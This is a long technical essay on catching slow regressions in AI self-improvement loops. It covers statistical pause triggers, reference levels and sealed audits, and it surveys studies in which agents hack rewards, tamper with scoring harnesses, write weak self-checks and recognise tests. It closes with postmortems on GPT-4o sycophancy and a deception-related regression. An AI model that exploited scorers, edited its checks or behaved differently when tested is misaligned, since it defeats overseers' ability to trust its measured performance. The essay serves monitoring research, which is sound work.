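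Medical statisticians call this process bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next trial, doctors may end up prescribing a drug that doesn't work.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials to see how often this would happen. Each chain began with a trial of an effective drug against placebo and continued with ten non-inferiority trials. A new drug had to retain at least half of the standard drug's effect, and it became the new standard if its estimated effect was also larger. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of settings.

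Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial. At most 6% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and at most 1% did in the largest trials. When the share of patients who could respond to the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, up to 16% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and up to 10% still did in the largest trials.

Candidates in an improvement loop depend on the incumbent because they inherit its faults, whereas new drugs in most of these simulations did not depend on the current standard. In the simulation closest to a loop, the average new drug was slightly worse than the standard at the time, and the share of responsive patients also fell. In one setting, this raised the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug from 0% to 23%. The share was 44% when the analysis also ignored the uncertainty in the standard drug's estimated effect.

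Lucky early results also contributed. In chains that later approved an ineffective drug, the first drug's estimated effect was larger on average than in other chains. Each new drug's estimated effect against placebo was its measured difference from the standard plus the standard's own estimated effect, so an early overestimate carried through the chain. Loop operators would make the same mistake if they estimated the current level by adding up the measured gains of all accepted changes, because a gate tends to accept changes whose gains were overestimated.

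Errors that shrink the measured difference between two treatments make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Broken test items and unreliable graders have a similar effect in an improvement loop because they shrink the measured loss. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent treatments from getting worse on average, so even a narrow margin may not be enough protection.

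### Updates to medical software

The closest studied precedent for an improvement loop is software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only algorithms that stayed fixed, but in 2019 it proposed letting companies update them under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such protocols. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved at least one of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

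The policies differed mainly in the reference level:

- Reset compares an update with the last approved version.
- Baseline compares it with the first version.
- BAC compares it with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points in these simulations.
- BABR makes the same comparisons, but it allows more errors when the software has really improved.

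In one scenario, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every update was an acceptable trade on its own, but any two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another scenario, a weak first version improved for 15 time points, then the proposals alternated between getting worse for ten time points and getting better for ten. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The figure for bad approvals is the largest expected number of them in any window of 15 time points.

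| Policy | Final specificity, steady trades (%) | Bad approvals | Final specificity, rise and fall (%) | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7 | 0 | 69.7 | 0 |
| Reset | 71.9 | 1.18 | 80.1 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 77.8 | 0.06 | 74.9 | 6.30 |
| BAC | 78.1 | 0 | 79.9 | 0 |
| BABR | 78.2 | 0 | 79.9 | 0 |

Reset approved about nine of the harmful trades and lost roughly 7 points on both measures. Baseline prevented most of that damage but was the worst of the four updating policies in the rise-and-fall scenario, because the first version was so weak that almost any later version was acceptable by comparison. Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions worked well in both scenarios.

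BABR adds a rule for recognising progress. An approved version becomes a benchmark only if a separate test shows that it is better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark gives the developer more error budget. Feng and colleagues considered counting approvals instead, but a developer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

The stricter policies slow down improvement. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, all policies ended at about 80% specificity, but average specificity over the run was 77.0% for Reset, 75.7% for BABR and 75.3% for BAC. Slower improvement seems a reasonable tradeoff for preventing a 7-point loss.

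The guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay the same. In a simulation where the versions' relative merits changed over time, BAC ended at 63% specificity, while keeping the first version would have given 77%. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore studies policies for changing data. Feng and colleagues also concluded that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without approving good updates much more slowly. They suggested a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

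### What it costs to catch a slow decline

A fixed anchor is the most direct remedy, but the operators must know its level precisely. To measure the starting version's pass rate with a standard error of 0.2 points, they need 40,000 items, as many as the suite uses in 100 days. They can instead run the frozen starting version beside every checkpoint on the same items. This doubles the number of daily evaluation runs but removes the effect of environment changes from the comparison. Pairing becomes less useful as the system moves away from its starting version, because the two disagree on more items.

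A cumulative loss budget limits the total loss instead of the loss per change. Suppose the operators allow a suite to lose at most 3 points over 40 acceptances. If they divide the budget equally, each change may lose only 0.075 points, and at a disagreement rate of 10% it takes about 1.1 million items to show that a harmless change meets this limit. Comparing the current version directly with the starting version takes far fewer items. If there has been no loss, about 1,100 items are enough to show that the total is under 3 points, even with a disagreement rate of 16%. If half of the budget has already been used, it takes about 4,400 items to show this.

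A moving average reduces the noise in daily scores. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives most weight to recent ones:

Eₜ = λ × scoreₜ + (1 − λ) × Eₜ₋₁.

With λ = 0.1, the standard error of the average settles at 0.46 points, compared with 2 for a single score. Setting the limit 2.8 standard errors below 80%, at 78.7%, gives an ARL of about 1,000. Ignoring noise, a decline of 0.1 points per checkpoint brings the average below this limit after about 21 checkpoints, slightly sooner than the calibrated CUSUM detects it. But a run of lucky scores can raise the average well above 80%, which delays detection of a later regression because the average must first fall back to 80%. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero whenever its sum would become negative.

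A trend test fits a line to recent scores and checks whether the slope is negative. It doesn't need a known starting level, so it can detect a slide from 90% to 86% that a fixed anchor at 80% would miss. But it is slower. With a limit of three standard errors, the operators need about 41 scores for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-point decline, and by then the system has lost about 4 points.

The operators can also combine charts designed for drops of several sizes. The next table shows when each chart would raise an alarm, given a fixed reference level, a threshold of 6.9 and no noise.

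| Drop the chart is designed for | Decline of 0.1 points per checkpoint | Decline of 0.02 points per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 29 checkpoints, 2.9 points lost | 78 checkpoints, 1.6 points lost |
| 2 points | 27 checkpoints, 2.7 points lost | 87 checkpoints, 1.7 points lost |
| 4 points | 32 checkpoints, 3.2 points lost | 126 checkpoints, 2.5 points lost |

The choice of chart makes little difference while the decline continues, but it matters more when a small loss stops growing. If the pass rate settles at 79.2%, the 1-point chart gains 0.075 units per checkpoint and reaches its threshold after about 92 checkpoints, while the 2-point chart gains nothing on average. Averaging three charts, as with the Shiryaev–Roberts mixture, raises the log threshold by 1.1, which adds about 15 checkpoints to the delay in this case and only one for the 0.1-point decline.

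Given these drawbacks, a sensible default is to run one chart against the fixed starting version and another against the best retested version. The first limits total loss, and the second protects gains. Splitting the false-alarm budget equally between them adds only log 2 ≈ 0.7 to each log threshold.

### SAHOO

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines several reference levels in a stopping rule for recursive self-improvement. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, revised its answer to each of 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The tasks covered programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering. The Goal Drift Index measures how far an answer has moved from the model's first answer. It is a weighted sum of the distances in meaning (weight 0.38), the distribution of recent answers (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12).

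A second measure, the regression risk, compares quality with the best earlier cycle:

R = Φ((Q_max − δ − Q̂)/σ).

Here Q_max is the best earlier quality score, δ is the smallest fall that counts, and Q̂ is the next cycle's score as forecast by a line fitted to the earlier scores. σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives the estimated probability that the next answer will be clearly worse than the best one. The rule raises this estimate if the trend is downward. A task stops when either measure exceeds its threshold, when an answer satisfies none of the explicit constraints, or when quality stops changing.

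Sahoo and colleagues calibrated the drift index on 18 tasks with three cycles each. People labelled which answers had drifted substantially, and the researchers chose the weights that best separated these from the rest. They set the threshold at the value with the highest F1 score, which balances missed drift against false alarms. The threshold was 0.44 for all three kinds of task.

Quality rose from 67.2% to 79.5% in programming and from 68.9% to 80.5% in mathematics, but only from 67.8% to 70.4% in truthfulness. The average drift index was between 0.32 and 0.35. All 170 constraint violations were in truthfulness answers, and more than half of them involved made-up information. Quality fell in 170 cycles, 117 of them in a single task that alternated between two kinds of answer.

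These results are weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Sahoo and colleagues expect unmonitored runs to drift more but did not run the same tasks without the safeguards. Individual tasks may also have exceeded the threshold even where the average did not. The index had a standard deviation of 0.12, so if its values were roughly normally distributed, about one in five would exceed 0.44. Some of the reported figures also conflict. The share of tasks that converged is 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another. The total of 3,780 cycles implies that all 189 tasks ran for the full 20 cycles, although most reportedly stopped early.

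The calibration is a larger problem for using the method as a pause trigger. Choosing the threshold to maximise F1 does not set a false-alarm rate or an ARL. Even if the threshold had raised no false alarms on the 18 calibration tasks, the true rate could be as high as 15% per task. The regression risk also has the weakness of any best-so-far reference, because Q_max tends to rise by chance over more cycles.

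The drift index also rises when the model replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, because it measures any change in meaning, harmful or not. An improvement loop should produce many such corrections, so a pass rate is a better basis for an automatic pause. Distance from the starting version is still useful for deciding what people should inspect.

### When to reset the reference level

A proven improvement is the clearest reason to move the reference level. As with Feng and colleagues' benchmarks, the new version should beat the old reference on items that were not used to select the new version. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 1,550 paired items at a disagreement rate of 10%. The operators can then raise the best-so-far reference and leave the fixed starting version in place.

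Replacing the fixed starting version is riskier. It may become necessary because the version no longer runs on current hardware, or because the system has changed so much that pairing no longer helps. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a bridge test for this purpose. The test compares the new reference with the old one on fresh samples, with its own share of the overall error budget. If every bridge test k guarantees a loss of at most ρₖ, and every version since the last replacement is at most ε below the current reference, the total loss from the original version is at most

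ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K,

where K is the number of replacements. With four replacements at 0.5 points each and a current tolerance of 1 point, the limit is 3 points, however many changes the gate has accepted. This limit holds only if all the bridge tests use the same measure and the same mix of tasks. It is also expensive to establish, because each 0.5-point bridge test needs about 25,000 paired items at a disagreement rate of 10%.

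The bridge test must show that the loss is small. An ordinary test that finds no significant loss is not enough, because a small or noisy test often misses a large one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example with a true loss of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10. A rule that rejects the new version only if the test detects a loss above 5 points accepts it 56% of the time, while a rule that requires proof of a loss under 5 points accepts it 0.08% of the time. Correcting for many tests makes the first rule even more lenient, because rejecting a version then requires stronger evidence.

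A pause trigger works like the first rule, so a long period without an alarm does not justify a reset. Regular resets can prevent the alarm. If the operators replace the reference level and restart the CUSUM from zero every 20 checkpoints, a decline of 0.1 points per checkpoint produces only about 2.8 units of evidence before each reset, well below the 6.9 needed for an alarm. The system loses 2 points between resets and 10 points over 100 checkpoints, just as it would if they compared each version with the one before.

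Sometimes the task changes, and the old reference level rewards behaviour that is no longer correct. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a dilemma this creates for agents that store what they learn. After a rule change, rejecting an update may preserve an obsolete rule, while accepting it may damage abilities that are still needed. Operators should therefore reset the reference level only for the items that the change affects. If they also need new items or a new grader, they should run the old reference version on the revised suite, so that any difference in scores comes from the system and not the test.

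A deliberate trade between capabilities also calls for a limited reset. If people accept a 3-point loss in translation for better coding, they can lower the translation reference by 3 points and record the loss against that suite's budget. The loop itself should not be able to make this change, because it could then lower the reference to match any regression.

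## Gaming of the monitored scores

Every rule so far treats a suite's score as the true pass rate plus random error. This assumption can fail because optimising a measure that stands in for a goal can make the measure stop tracking the goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. An improvement loop optimises its scores in every round, so its operators have to expect this.

### Three ways a score stops tracking performance

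In the mildest form of gaming, selection favours candidates that benefit from a flaw in the test, although nothing in the loop aims at the flaw. Gong and colleagues point out that even a fixed evaluator can distort selection if it is biased, and language-model graders often prefer certain styles. Suppose candidates' real effects on performance have a standard deviation of a points, and their gains from the flaw vary independently with a standard deviation of b points. The loop measures only the sum of the two. If both are normally distributed around zero, the flaw accounts for a share b²/(a² + b²) of the average measured gain. That share is half when a and b are equal, and it rises to 80% if real improvements become scarce and a falls to half of b.

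Selection of this kind breaks the assumption that a higher expected score means better performance. Fresh items correct ordinary overfitting, but they do not help here if the same flawed grader marks them. Such flaws are hard to remove. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 26 of the 500 tasks in an expert-reviewed benchmark still had tests that accepted wrong solutions a year later. If a system's true pass rate is 80%, passing all 26 would raise its score by about 1 point and hide half of a 2-point drop.

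A system can also find and exploit a scoring error, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping forms, one in which the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing and one in which a bug in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. Operators have to change the scoring rule to fix the first and repair the environment to fix the second. When a system exploits either kind of error, operators can no longer assume that an item's result depends on how well the system did the task.

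Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the system then behaves differently, its test results no longer represent its behaviour in use. This can happen even if the grader is perfect and the system has never seen the test items.

### What no threshold can detect

A trigger can detect a regression only if the regression changes the distribution of the scores the trigger monitors. If the system's real behaviour gets worse while that distribution stays exactly the same, the regression doesn't affect the alarm time, which depends only on the scores. A trigger with an ARL of 1,000 will still raise an alarm after 1,000 checkpoints on average, but the alarm will be unrelated to the regression. Lowering the threshold makes that alarm come sooner and makes false alarms more frequent by the same factor.

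Partial masking is almost as damaging. If the true pass rate on a suite falls by 2 points while an exploited flaw adds 1.5, the measured rate falls by only 0.5 points. Evidence then accumulates at one-sixteenth of the usual rate, so the estimated delay rises from 14 checkpoints to about 220.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, express the limit as an inequality for an acceptance gate. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless candidate and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

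α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that harmless and harmful candidates assign to any event the gate can observe. Rejection is one such event. Its probability is α for harmless candidates and 1 − β for harmful ones, so 1 − β − α cannot exceed TV. If TV is 10%, at least one of the two error rates is 45% or more. The gate can do better only with evidence that separates the two kinds of candidate more clearly.

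### Exploitation in automated research

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often research agents take a shortcut when one is available. It used three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted flaw that let an agent raise its score on a public test set, but not on a hidden one, without learning anything useful. Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, and two language-model judges classified an average of 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 21% to 76% across agents. A written rule against such shortcuts reduced the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The planted flaws probably make these rates higher than in a typical loop, and the agents are older than the best models of late 2026. But the small effect of the written rule is a good reason not to rely on instructions to prevent shortcuts.

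In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used the model GPT-5.6 Luna to search the published code changes from other researchers' loops for edits that compromised how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its versions. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of iterations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for HyperAgents, which can also revise its own improvement procedure, and 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for better workflows. The final best agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents contained an average of 3.5 and 5.2 flagged edits, respectively, some of them from the first ten iterations.

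These rates may be too high. When Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that error rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding. But the harmless edits closely resembled the tampering, so the auditor may make fewer mistakes on ordinary code. The definition of tampering also doesn't require intent, so the findings include flaws that selection happened to favour.

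An agent can exploit a scorer very quickly. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. On one task, where smaller models scored better, progress had stalled at six parameters. In the next session, the agent cut the scorer's parameter count to one in two and a half minutes by moving weights to where the scorer did not count them.

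### Checks that a system writes for itself

A capable system's own tests may not reveal its regressions. Guo and colleagues had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revise both over ten rounds. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. But in hidden games, 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play.

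Monitored scores can be misleading even without deliberate cheating, because a model's tests can share the mistaken assumptions of its program. Guo and colleagues tried two stricter rules for the tests, and neither helped. One rule forbade any weakening of the tests, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of six models finished with a worse program for the game Breakout than with no rule.

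Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found a similar weakness in checks that run after deployment. Agents wrote programs for five tasks and improved them until they scored highly. Some program formats required checks that report when the program's assumptions no longer hold. The researchers then changed the environment, for instance by delaying an observation, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

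The checks written by the coding agent Codex missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in another game, 64% in managing a simulated online service and 89% in compiling daily reports. In the fifth task, they caught all eight failures. Codex could usually fix what the checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all 92 in the service and report tasks, including failures in programs that had no checks.

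A much simpler alarm, which sounded when a program's success count fell below half its usual level, worked better, missing only 7% to 9% of failures in the two games and the service task. Codex also wrote better checks once it knew that they were the only way it would be called back. The share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% on new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% on new report programs, but checks by three open models still missed 84% to 100%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a few of the changes caused most of the failures. Still, the results favour triggers based on outcomes that the operators record themselves.

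### Models that recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or from real use (333). The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of the three large companies in the study did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

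Developers already treat the problem as serious. Anthropic withheld the full results of a safety suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests (documentation quoted in Willison, 2025). For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always express in its reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator also declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

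Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

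deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a simple model of the effect. If a system fails a share p of real tasks, recognises a share d of test items, and avoids a share ε of its usual failures on those items, its measured failure rate is

p(1 − dε).

A constant dε makes a regression look smaller than it is but leaves it visible, whereas a dε that grows during the run can hide it from the trigger. If the real failure rate doubles from 2% to 4% while dε rises from 0 to 0.5, the measured rate stays at 2%. Such growth is plausible. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that expressed awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

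### A chart on the gap between public and private scores

Private items can reveal exploitation if it raises the loop's scores only on the public items. Operators should write the private items separately and use a different grader for them, because a flaw in a shared grader would affect both sets. As with a trigger's sealed items, leaks make the private items less useful over time, so operators have to replace them regularly.

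The monitored quantity is the public score minus the private score. Detecting a 3-point divergence in a single comparison, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, requires the variance of this difference to be at most (0.03/2.487)². At a pass rate of 80%, each set contributes 0.16 divided by its number of items to this variance. The table shows how many private items the operators need.

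| Public items | Private items needed for a 3-point gap |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | about 1,100 |
| 5,000 | about 1,400 |
| 2,200 | about 2,200 |
| 1,500 | about 4,100 |
| 1,000 | no number is enough |

With 1,000 public items, the noise in the public score alone is too large. A CUSUM can use smaller samples at each checkpoint because it accumulates evidence across them. If each checkpoint uses 400 fresh items from each pool, the gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a 3-point divergence adds 0.56 units of evidence each time. A single chart with an ARL of at least 1,000 therefore needs about 12 checkpoints, or 4,900 private items, to detect the divergence. If 50 such charts share the false-alarm budget, detection takes about 19 checkpoints and 7,700 private items per suite.

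The gap may be above zero even without gaming, because the private items may be harder. Operators should therefore measure it on the starting version and track changes from there. In Prasad and colleagues' classification task, the median gap was 25 points in runs that the judges called reward hacking and 0.5 points in the others. This difference is partly due to the judges having seen the hidden scores, but it suggests that severe exploitation is easy to detect this way.

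Ordinary overfitting can also open a gap, so an alarm is a reason to inspect the system, not proof of exploitation. If the gap closes, the loop may have dropped the exploit, or the private items may have leaked and become exploitable too. Newly written items can distinguish these two cases. The chart cannot detect evaluation awareness if the system recognises both sets of items as tests.

### Alarms on sudden gains

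Pause triggers normally respond to falling scores, but a sudden rise can also be a sign of gaming. In the running example, suppose the operators know each suite's recent level precisely and want only one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints across all 50 suites. Each suite then needs an upper limit 4.1 standard errors, or 8.2 points, above its recent level. Exploits that add less than this to a suite's score will usually go undetected.

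Real progress can also exceed the limit, so the alarm should hold the new version for inspection. In ZayxShawn's experiments, removing one harmful instruction raised a small model's score by about 57 points. The alarm relies on genuine gains staying within a known range, and it becomes less useful if progress accelerates or if the loop learns the limit and keeps only changes below it.

Test items with a known maximum expected score give a clearer signal. One of Prasad and colleagues' tasks used coin tosses as the correct answers, so no honest method could average more than 50% on new cases. On 400 such items the standard error is 2.5 points, so a score above 60% almost certainly means that the answers leaked or the scoring failed. But the judges found reward hacking in only 16% of runs on this task, compared with 83% and 73% on the other two, so a normal score on such items is weak evidence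 that the other suites are sound.

Stopping a loop when it runs out of real improvements can also help, because false gains make up a larger share of accepted changes once real gains become rare. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, built an e-detector that accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that new candidates still gain at least 1 point on average. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, it stopped the loop at round 4 of 40. The version it returned answered 82.4% of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for the full run. On another benchmark, it stopped before a late update that exploited the scoring. However, the detector does not recognise exploitation, so an early exploit would register as a large improvement and keep the loop running.

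### Random samples of real use

Grading real work avoids the problem of systems recognising tests. In deVadoss's design, an auditor randomly chooses which upcoming tasks to grade and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the choice without revealing it. The auditor grades those tasks only after the system has finished them. Because the system cannot tell which tasks are in the sample, the sample's failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the true rate, even if the system recognises every ordinary test.

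deVadoss compared this with ordinary testing in a simulation that involved no actual models. The rule certified a system if 400 graded tasks gave strong evidence of a failure rate below 5%. A system that really failed 6% of tasks, recognised every test and then avoided 60% of its failures passed the ordinary test 74% of the time. It passed the audit of real use 0.2% of the time. Loop operators could also chart the gap between test scores and such a sample, adjusted for differences in the task mix, to see whether test behaviour is becoming less representative.

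The design requires someone independent to grade the outcomes afterwards, and the system must not be able to observe which tasks are being graded while it acts. Covering rare kinds of task requires a large sample. In deVadoss's example, a category that makes up 1% of real use needs 312 graded tasks, which means sampling about 31,200 in total. The baseline also becomes outdated as users bring different tasks. If the system has no users yet, the loop can only sample the work the system does for its developers.

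### Sealed audits

A sealed audit is a fixed test that the loop cannot edit or inspect and that returns very little information. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, calculate how far such an audit can overstate progress. Let Êₜ be the error rate of version t on the audit items. The measured improvements add up to

(Ê₀ − Ê₁) + (Ê₁ − Ê₂) + … + (Ê_T₋₁ − Ê_T) = Ê₀ − Ê_T,

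because all the intermediate terms cancel. If every version's measured error is within Δ of its true error, the total overstates true progress by at most 2Δ, no matter how many rounds the loop runs. For N possible versions and n audit items, Δ is √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)), the same bound as for reused tests. With 1,000 possible versions and a δ of 5%, the limit 2Δ is 23 points for 400 items and 4.2 points for 12,000. If the audit's results influence later versions, N has to cover every version that the loop could have produced in response.

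The terms cancel only if declines count as well as gains and every version faces the same audit. Mittal and Gupta tested both conditions on synthetic grid puzzles, measuring error as a prediction loss. When they counted only gains, a model that had become slightly worse appeared to have improved by 1.42 units. When they scored a model on its own stream of training tasks, its progress looked about 40 times as large as on the audit.

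In a simulation, an attacker received exact scores for 8,000 queries to a 200-item audit. The false gain was 3.24 units, about twice the limit of 1.64, and it exceeded the limit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or reporting only new records kept the false gain below the limit every time.

Guo and colleagues used a sealed audit as an acceptance gate called SEAL. It compares each candidate with the incumbent in hidden games, rejects clear regressions, and tells the agent only whether the change was accepted. In a small trial on Breakout with equal numbers of proposals, the final programs averaged 15.4 points with SEAL and 7.7 with no gate. But a gate that used the agent's own tests averaged 13.9, so most of the benefit in this trial came from being able to keep the old version. In another comparison, revealing the audit scores lowered the final result for five of six models and left the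 sixth unchanged. The evidence that secrecy helps is modest, because each condition had only three runs and results varied widely between them.

Sealing a test protects it from the loop but does not ensure that it measures the right thing. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the separate deployment games from 17.6 to 13.8.

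## What monitoring in practice has caught and missed

AI companies have described several regressions that reached their users, and users noticed most of them before the companies' own tests detected them. The accounts contain no statistical alarm rules, but their dates and traffic figures are enough to estimate roughly what a better rule would have detected. The record is longer in medicine, where hospitals and vaccine programmes have used CUSUM charts and related tests for about two decades. Later investigations have often established which alarms were correct.

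The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). The table includes only regressions that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay may be longer.

| Regression | Introduced | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
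| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude's output contains stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler fault affects Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
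| Claude Code has to write shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, personality and safety, and had run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the A/B test liked it. Two days after the rollout finished, early use and user feedback showed clearly that something was wrong.

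More test items would not have helped, because the update's training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that preference could raise both the training reward and the test result.

A separate sycophancy suite could have detected the change quickly. If the share of sycophantic answers had risen from 5% to 10%, a CUSUM designed for that rise would have gained about 8 units of evidence at each checkpoint of 400 items. The alarm threshold for 50 suites is 10.8, so the CUSUM would typically have raised an alarm within two checkpoints.

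OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception, even when its measurements are imperfect. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had also become less lazy, but OpenAI did not let that gain offset the losses. This is the clearest recent case of a company catching a regression before release. The reports give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the regressions were or whether OpenAI would have released the model if they had been smaller.

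### Faults that affect a small share of requests

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from the systems that serve its models, not from changes to the models. A routing error at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. After a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, when user complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had not detected the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

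A better threshold would not have caught the error in its first weeks. Suppose a misrouted request was 10 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.08 points, and a CUSUM on 400 requests a day would take more than 20 years to detect the change. If the affected share had stayed at 16%, the pass rate would have fallen by 1.6 points and detection would have taken about 22 days.

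Testing each type of server separately would have been far more effective, because ordinary requests on the wrongly used servers would have scored the full 10 points lower, or five standard errors, and the alarm would have come within about two checkpoints. Splitting 50 suites across three types of server makes 150 charts but adds only log 3 = 1.1 to each log threshold. The drawback is that each type of server needs its own 400 test items.

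The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A narrow test can easily detect such a fault because healthy systems almost never make this mistake. If these characters normally appeared in one English answer in 100,000 and the fault raised this to one in 1,000, a sample of 20,000 answers would contain about 20 cases instead of 0.2. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

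The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault appeared only with certain settings and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noted that unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer, seemed to be missing. His criticism is reasonable, because comparing the fast calculation with an exact one involves no sampling noise. Engineers could find such an error without a large suite, as long as they tested the settings that trigger it.

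### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. There were three causes, each affecting different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Only two of the three were regressions that the tests had missed.

The remaining one was a deliberate tradeoff. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed that this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. It had misjudged how much loss in quality users would accept, and it reversed the decision after they said they preferred the better results.

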